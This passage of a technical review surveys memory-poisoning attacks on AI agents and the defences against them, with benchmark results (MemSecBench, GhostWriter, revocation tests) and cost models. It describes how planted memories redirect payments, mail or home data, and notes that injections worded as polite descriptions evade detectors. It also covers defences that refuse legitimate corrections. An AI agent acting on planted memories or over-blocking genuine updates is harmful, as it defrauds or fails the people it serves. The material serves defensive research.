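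These delays weaken the argument that an old memory is probably sound because it has caused no trouble for six months. A planted memory also causes no trouble until something triggers it.

### Removing a false memory without losing true ones

When an agent starts behaving oddly, the memory responsible may look ordinary. *DriftGuard* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how much each retrieved memory contributes to the change in behaviour, instead of flagging memories that look suspicious. A simple way to do this would be to repeat the decision, leaving out a different memory each time. If the agent stops paying 9026 when the February record is left out, that record was responsible. This test fails when several records agree, because the agent will still pay 9026 if only one of them is left out.

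The benchmark by Chen and colleagues, MemSecBench, tests whether an agent can repair its own memory. It contains 310 cases set in 48 work and household contexts, and each case has three stages:

1. **Write.** Malicious content reaches the agent during an ordinary task, and the researchers check whether the memory store now holds it. If it does, they make two copies of the store.
2. **Execute.** Working from one copy, the agent receives a normal task that doesn't mention the memory. The attack succeeds only if the agent recalls the content, acts on it and produces a specified harmful result.
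3. **Forget.** Working from the other copy, the agent has to remove or neutralise the malicious content and keep every legitimate memory on the case's list. The prompt is the same in every case and doesn't identify the false memory.

In one case, the attacker plants a rule in a smart-home assistant that it should share device faults, camera information and a network overview with an after-sales group without asking again. The homeowner later asks for a routine maintenance summary. In the four configurations that the researchers describe in detail, the assistant finds the rule and sends the information.

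They tested 24 configurations, which combined two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models. On average, the malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases. The agent recalled it in 76.1%, acted on it in 53.7% and completed the harmful action in 50.3%. The table shows how repair went in the cases where the content had persisted:

| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
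|---|---|
| Removed the malicious content and kept all the required memories | 56.1% |
| Removed the malicious content but lost at least one required memory | 30.2% |
| Kept the required memories but left the malicious content | 6.4% |
| Failed at both | 7.3% |

Counting only removals would have given 86.3%. The 30.2-point difference comes from repairs that damaged the store. In the supplier example, an agent that deleted 9026 might also delete the supplier's payment terms or the name of its real contact.

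Repair rates vary widely around these averages. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93.3% of poisoned cases on OpenClaw but only 24.0% on Hermes, so neither the model nor the memory system determines the result by itself. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per configuration, and a language model that agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time judged most of the outcomes. Small differences between configurations therefore mean little, but a gap of nearly 70 points is hard to attribute to chance or judging errors.

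### Revoked memories that still guide the agent

A versioned memory marks a false record as invalid instead of deleting it. The mark helps only if it stops the agent from using the record. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this on Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee. They gave each system an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a newer one that prohibited it. In one scenario, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors. The researchers then asked an ordinary question, passed the retrieved records to a language model and let it choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

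When the researchers described the policy change in plain text, none of the five systems reliably enforced it. Mem0, LangMem and cognee stored both policies without recording that one had replaced the other. Zep recorded the revocation in six of nine scenarios but did not expose this to the application. Graphiti recorded it in four but still returned revoked records.

Shen and colleagues also wrote the revocation directly in each system's own format, except for Zep, which doesn't allow this. LangMem and cognee then deleted the old policy, and Mem0 left it out of search results by default. Graphiti returned it in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 did the same when the researchers set it to include expired records. In these last two setups, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of trials. The rate for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and more capable models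 were no safer as a group. The models received the text of both policies without the marks or dates that showed which was current, so they had no sound basis for choosing between them.

A written instruction to ignore superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. Removing revoked records from the search results lowered it to zero. A provenance check would not have helped, because both policies came from the organisation itself. TMA-NM could correctly label the old policy as coming from a trusted source, but the label wouldn't show that the organisation had since withdrawn it.

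The zero result came from a test in which the agent made one decision and stored nothing. In a further test on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took cases in which an agent had followed the revoked policy. They saved the agent's decision as a new record, then gave other agents related tasks. Even with revoked records filtered out of the search, these agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs on the first task and 83.1% on the third. The filter removed the old policy but kept the saved decision, which counted as a current record.

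That test wrote the decision directly into the store. When decisions went through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories, the system kept only 12% of them, and the rate of unsafe actions was 7.5% to 12.8%. The danger is therefore greatest when a developer logs the agent's decisions and lets the agent read the log as memory.

Asking another agent to review the decision gave little protection. The reviewer searched the same store with its own question and did not see the first agent's reasoning. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action and the filter was off, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of cases. Filtering every agent's search prevented all the unsafe actions in this test.

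Shen and colleagues also built a guard for systems that do not expose the revocation mark. It looks for conflicts among the retrieved records and withholds the older one. An early version inferred the age of undated records from their order in the search results. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records when it cannot determine which is older. In one Mem0 test, it still withheld 6 of 24 current records.

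### Recording what each memory depends on

The system kept the saved decision after the policy was revoked because it had no record that the decision depended on the policy. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a method for keeping such records, called a truth maintenance system. It runs alongside a program that draws conclusions, and it stores the reasons for each one. A belief is "in", meaning the program currently holds it, as long as at least one of its reasons is valid. Otherwise it is "out". In the simplest case, a reason is valid when all the beliefs it lists are in.

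Applied to the February fraud, the records might look like this:

| Memory | Reasons |
|---|---|
| A. The February email is genuine. | Assumption |
| B. The supplier's account is 9026. | A |
| C. April's payment went to the right account. | B |
| D. Future payments should repeat April's. | C |
| E. The supplier's contact is Ms Okafor. | Either A or a clerk's phone call to the supplier |

When the clerk discovers the fraud, the system withdraws A. B then has no valid reason and goes out, followed by C and D. E stays in because of the phone call. The system has withdrawn the false account and the precedent based on it, but has kept a true fact that arrived in the same email. If the email later turns out to be genuine, restoring A also restores B, C and D without anyone entering them again.

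The method also guards against circular support. A memory store might treat April's payment as evidence for account 9026, and account 9026 as evidence that April's payment was correct. Each belief would then still have a reason after the system withdrew A. Doyle's system withdraws both, because it requires every belief to rest on a chain of reasons that does not lead back to that belief.

When two beliefs contradict each other, the system can trace them to the assumptions behind them. It would trace 4471 and 9026 to the March invoice and the February email. The trace would not show which assumption was false, so a rule or a person would still have to choose which one to withdraw.

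Identifying the reasons is the larger difficulty. Doyle designed the method for programs that reach conclusions through explicit steps and can list what they used. A language model may draw on anything in its context and can't reliably identify what influenced its output. MemLineage's links between memories only approximate these influences. Links that are too broad would cause unrelated memories to be withdrawn along with the February email, and a missed link between the email and the saved payment would leave the false precedent in memory.

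### Letting trust expire

All these repairs begin when someone discovers a problem. A system can instead let every anchor lose trust as it ages, so that an undiscovered error doesn't keep its protection forever. Sunil and colleagues include time-based decay of trust in one of the defences they propose. A simple version halves a memory's trust every *h* days. After *a* days, the trust is:

trust = initial trust × 2^(−a/h)

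Suppose, for illustration, that an anchor starts with a trust of 0.9, its trust halves every 90 days, and a new email has a trust of 0.3. The anchor's trust falls to the email's level after 90 × log₂ 3 days, or about 143 days. From then on, an emailed invoice from the real supplier can replace an anchor that holds the thief's account, but the thief's email can just as easily replace one that holds the supplier's account. A shorter half-life reduces both the time a false anchor lasts and the time a thief has to wait to replace a true one.

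Renewing trust whenever the agent uses a memory would not separate true memories from false ones either. The agent reads the account number each time it pays the supplier, so a false number in regular use would never expire. Expiry would work better against a planted memory that goes unused for a long time. Such memories are a real concern. Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight told IT Pro that the effects of poisoning may not become visible for weeks or months.

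Expiry is more useful if it triggers a check than if it lets the next message set the account number. When the period ends, the system could stop payments until a clerk confirms the account with the supplier. The supplier would confirm 4471 and reject 9026, which the system couldn't do from the memory's age alone. A company that checked 200 suppliers every 90 days would make about 810 calls a year, and a false account could still receive payments for up to 90 days. The clerk would also have to get the phone number from somewhere other than the agent's memory, because a thief who planted the account number could have planted the phone number too.

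## How many genuine corrections are lost

When a clerk phones a supplier to confirm a new account, the supplier usually says the change is real. Most claims that are checked are honest, so checking mainly burdens honest people. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often claims are false and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When to accept a conflicting claim

Suppose a claim contradicts a stored memory. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, given everything the system knows about it. Let H_refuse be the harm of refusing the claim if it is true, and H_accept the harm of accepting it if it is false. The system should accept the claim when refusing it has the greater expected harm:

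p × H_refuse > (1 − p) × H_accept

Solving for *p* gives the probability above which the system should accept:

p > H_accept / (H_accept + H_refuse)

Take the email about account 9026, with invented figures for the losses. If the agent refuses a genuine change, the payment bounces and the company loses $200 in late fees and staff time. If it accepts a false one, the company loses $20,000. The agent should therefore accept the new account only if it is more than 99.0% likely to be genuine (20,000 / 20,200). For a runner's new 5 km time, refusing a correct time and accepting a false one do about the same small harm, so the agent should accept the time if it is more than 50% likely to be correct.

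A third option is to check by phone. If a call costs $10 and always gives the right answer, calling is better than accepting or refusing outright whenever *p* is between 5% and 99.95%. For bank details, that range covers nearly every doubtful case.

Finding *p* is difficult. Nous calculates a probability for every value, but it relies on reliabilities that Singh assigned by hand or that a model estimated from the wording.

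### When most conflicting claims are honest

The following numbers are illustrative. Of 1,000 claims that contradict a memory, 10 are attacks and 990 are genuine corrections. A check holds back 95% of the attacks and 10% of the corrections:

| | Attacks | Genuine corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 9.5 | 99 | 108.5 |
| Accepted | 0.5 | 891 | 891.5 |

The check holds about 109 claims, and 99 of them are genuine because corrections far outnumber attacks. A held claim is therefore still 91% likely to be true. That is too low for a bank account, where the threshold is 99%, but more than enough for a running time. Claims the check lets through are 99.94% likely to be true, so the agent can accept even new bank details among them.

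Catching more attacks would hardly change what the user sees. If the check held all 10 attacks, the user would still see 99 genuine corrections alongside them. Reducing the share of genuine corrections it holds from 10% to 1% would leave about 19 held claims, half of them attacks.

The outcome also depends on what happens to the held claims. With the costs above:

| Treatment of held claims | Attacks accepted | Loss to fraud | Other costs | Total |
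|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system refuses them all | 0.5 | $10,000 | $19,800 for lost corrections | $29,800 |
| A clerk phones the supplier about each one | 0.5 | $10,000 | $1,085 for calls | $11,085 |
| A clerk approves each one without checking | 10 | $200,000 | Almost none | $200,000 |

If a clerk approves everything, all 10 attacks get through and the check is useless. But approving without checking is right about ten times out of eleven, so the clerk's experience will seem to justify it.

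### Whether people read what they approve

Research on AI agents suggests that many people approve requests without checking them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 users of AI agents described how they handled permission requests. Only 3 read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically. Some had turned on a mode that skips all approval requests because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the approval request gave too little information. For example, it might show the command that runs a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

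Careful reviewers may also relax over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who reviewed code written by AI agents approved more of it as time went on while writing 28% fewer comments. The paper argues that habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. It can't fully rule out justified trust, since reviewers who have learned that the code is good may reasonably put in somewhat less effort.

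*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving, so it does not show that the user wants the system to make the same decision in future. A memory system should therefore not raise a sender's trust tier just because a clerk keeps clicking "allow".

The usual alternative is to let a model decide. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated review that they can't inspect.

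All these findings concern permissions and code, so the rates may differ for changes to memory, but the reasons for poor review would still apply. For example, if a request reads only "Replace 4471 with 9026?", the clerk has nothing to check.

### The cost when nobody is attacking

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what four simple defences cost in ordinary conversation. The test used the first 150 messages of five LoCoMo dialogues and 255 questions about them, with no attacks. Bhowmik ran each setup three times on the same model and memory system, changing only the defence:

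| Defence | Harmless items stopped | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking phrases typical of prompt injection | None of 2,250 messages | +0.7 | 0% |
| Blocking messages that did not come from the user | None of 2,250 messages | +0.8 | 0% |
| A model judging each message before storage | 9 of 2,250 messages | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| A model judging each memory at retrieval | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
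| All four together | 9 messages and 101 memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy. The 95% intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gains as benefits because blocking one message changes which memories the system extracts afterwards, and differences between memory stores can change the results on their own. Accuracy on one conversation shifted by 9 points under the second defence, even though that defence had blocked nothing.

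At retrieval, the model rejected only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory because each question drew on ten. A reviewer examined 50 of these rejections, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, and found only 2 justified by the memory's content. Another 26 had removed something relevant to the question, but only 3 of those turned a right answer into a wrong one, so accuracy did not reflect much of this loss. The model had little basis for its judgments because it saw each memory without the question or the message the memory came from. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens.

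An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the retrieval check. Bhowmik later found that about two-thirds of that loss came from using a different model to answer the questions when the check was on.

These small losses don't show that the defences let genuine corrections through. Singh found that LoCoMo contains few real conflicts. Its messages also carry no record of origin, so the second defence could not have blocked anything. Losses can be much larger elsewhere. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

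### Corrections from sources with low trust

Many more genuine corrections are lost when true information arrives through a channel with a low trust rating. Singh gave a truthful source a trust tier of 0.3 and had it correct Nous in synthetic scenarios. Nous gave the right current value every time without the limit, but only 54% of the time on average with it. Accuracy with the limit was 88% in scenarios with sparse conflicts and 21% in those with many false statements. In a slot with two possible values, a tier of 0.3 is below the break-even point, so each true correction lowers Nous's confidence in the correct value.

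Karunanidhi's tests of Aegis show when such a limit does less damage. In a store under attack where most of the untrusted memories were harmless, giving provenance more weight raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%. The extra weight caused the collapse described earlier only when the answers were in untrusted memories.

Louck nevertheless reports that TMA-NM allowed 100% of legitimate actions, the same as an agent with no defence. Two features of the test explain much of the difference from Nous. The limit in Nous affects what the agent believes, so a lost correction shows up as a wrong answer. TMA-NM restricts only consequential actions, such as payments, and its score does not measure whether the agent knows the current account number. Independent trusted sources also supported the legitimate actions in Louck's test, whereas the truthful source that had to correct Nous in Singh's test was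 low-tier.

TMA-NM asks the user about legitimate actions that lack two trusted confirmations. If 40% of the 990 genuine corrections in the earlier example had those confirmations, and the agent needed to act on every correction, TMA-NM would ask the user about the other 594. The illustrative check held only 99 of the 990.

The requests could also recur, because each authorisation covers only one payment. A clerk who approves May's payment to 9026 would have to approve June's too, unless trusted sources confirm the account or the clerk enters the number as their own instruction.

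### Setting a trust threshold

Many defences score each claim and accept those above a threshold. Sunil and colleagues tested this on their hospital agent with 101 attempts to redirect one patient's records to another. The system scored each candidate memory from 0 to 1, partly by looking for dangerous code and phrases typical of poisoning. It also compared the agent's answers with the dataset's correct answers, which an agent in real use would not have.

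With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones. None scored above 0.4. This kept out the poisoned memories but left the agent with no new ones.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 malicious and 28 harmless, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Every rejected candidate scored 0.4 or lower, so moving the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0 would not have changed which ones it accepted. Sunil and colleagues call for calibrating thresholds more carefully, but no threshold can separate true from false memories that have the same score. Checking the scores again at retrieval wouldn't have helped either.

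When scores do carry some information, the best threshold depends on the stakes. The last two columns of this table apply the earlier illustrative figures (10 attacks, 990 genuine corrections and a loss of $200 for each correction refused) to Louck's test of a content filter. In that test, a lower cut-off blocks more.

| Cut-off | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed | Total loss if each fraud costs $20,000 | Total loss if each fraud costs $200,000 |
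|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | $198,000 | $198,000 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% | $139,000 | $206,000 |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% | $66,000 | $399,000 |
| 50 | 22.2% | 88.9% | $66,000 | $466,000 |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100% | $52,000 | $518,000 |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100% | $111,000 | $1,112,000 |

For the smaller fraud, the best cut-off is 75, which allows every legitimate action and about a quarter of the attacks. For the larger one, it is best to block everything. A single threshold for a whole memory store would therefore be wrong for many of its contents. The percentages are rough, because Louck tested only 27 legitimate cases and 81 attacks.

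### GhostWriter and AM-Sentry

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack and a defence on AI office assistants that work with facts that change during the week. Their attack, GhostWriter, hides false information in an email or calendar invitation. In one example, the email gives a false new address for a colleague, and the assistant later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

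Across five memory systems and four language models, the assistant stored the false information about 98% of the time, and the attack changed its later behaviour about 60% of the time. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the attack messages written as commands but only 6% of those written as descriptions or polite requests.

Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three settings for deciding what to store. The loosest asks a model whether the information will be useful. The middle one has the model score four properties from 0 to 1, then calculates:

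usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

AM-Sentry's middle setting stores a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. Suppose the thief's email gets the highest score for future use, 0 for trust, 0.1 for type and 0.2 for origin, the value for an untrusted email. Its usefulness is then 0.6 and its vulnerability 0.08, so AM-Sentry stores it. The vulnerability of a fact or contact detail can never exceed 0.1, whoever sent it, so the middle setting can't reject a stranger's account number on this measure, though it can reject a stranger's instruction.

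The strictest setting uses seven scores and a second model that looks for signs that the email has manipulated the first. It rejects anything that scores below 0.6 on vulnerability, where a low score means the memory could change the agent's behaviour. A new account number, genuine or not, changes where the agent sends money, so this rule could block the supplier's real notice as well as the thief's. A contradiction with existing memories counts for only a tenth of the final score.

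The strictest setting cut the share of malicious memories stored to 15% on average for three of the four models, but the share was still 77% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a screen at retrieval brought overall attack success below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

To measure how the checks affect legitimate information, Torres and colleagues gave each assistant five days of simulated emails and meetings, including extended deadlines and changed contact details. They then tested whether it could recall and act on both the changed and unchanged facts. For A-Mem, the memory system they discuss in most detail, the stricter settings lowered a word-overlap score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by at most 0.04 with most models. The score fell further with Llama because it blocked legitimate memories indiscriminately.

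This test gives better evidence about corrections than one in which facts rarely change. But the main results average the changed and unchanged facts together, so a loss confined to corrections could be hard to see. Torres and colleagues also wrote the test themselves and did not try the defence against attackers who knew about it.

### Ways to let corrections through

A system that refuses a claim can still give it another way into memory. The main routes differ in what they cost and whom they fail:

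| Route | Main cost | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent corroboration | Connections to other trusted sources, and waiting for them | Anyone whose correction only one source can confirm |
| User confirmation | The user's time and attention | Users who get too many requests or can't check the answer |
| Stricter checks for higher stakes | Deciding in advance which claims are dangerous | People with urgent, high-value corrections, and victims of claims that looked minor |
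| Quarantine with later review | Delay, and a reviewer's time | Anyone who needs the new value before the review |

Corroboration works well for a large supplier whose details appear in a company register and whose bank can confirm its account. A sole trader who announces a new account by email may have neither a register entry nor a bank that can confirm the change. When Louck's tests required two confirmations, TMA-NM allowed every action that had two and none that had only one. Requiring a third confirmation helps against compromised sources, but it sends more genuine corrections to the user.

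User confirmation depends on what the request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing provenance as evidence that a person can read and check. For the supplier, the request could show that 9026 comes from an outside email, that the company has paid 4471 since March and that nobody has confirmed the change. It could also include a phone number from the signed contract.

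Limited permissions can reduce the number of requests. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, limits "Always Allow" to a set boundary, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary requests. A clerk could similarly allow messages from a supplier's known address to change contact names and delivery dates but not bank details. Someone who took over that address could still change the permitted details.

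It follows from the decision rule that checks should be stricter when more is at stake. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions, at least three for large payments or changes to permissions, and the user's authorisation for the most serious actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation when an action is hard to undo.

The stakes may not be clear when a claim arrives. *MemPoison* gives an example in three messages: a company has two environments for running its software, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain web address, which belongs to the attacker. Each statement looks like an ordinary update. A check at storage must either admit them or also block many harmless updates like them. A check before the agent acts can take the consequences into account, because the planned action, sending software to that address, is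 known by then.

An agent that quarantines a claim still needs a rule for what to do until someone reviews it. If it keeps paying 4471 while the claim about 9026 waits, a genuine correction has no effect until the review. Pausing payments to that supplier is safer, but an attacker could then delay payments at will by sending false notices. At five minutes per claim, a reviewer would need about nine hours for the 109 held claims in the earlier example, and any claims that nobody has time to review are in effect refused.

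A record of refusals can help the reviewer decide where to start. Louck suggests looking for denials that cluster on one source, which may mean the source is mislabeled. If the system has held five notices in the same supplier's name, someone should find out whether they came from a thief or from the real supplier, still waiting to be paid.
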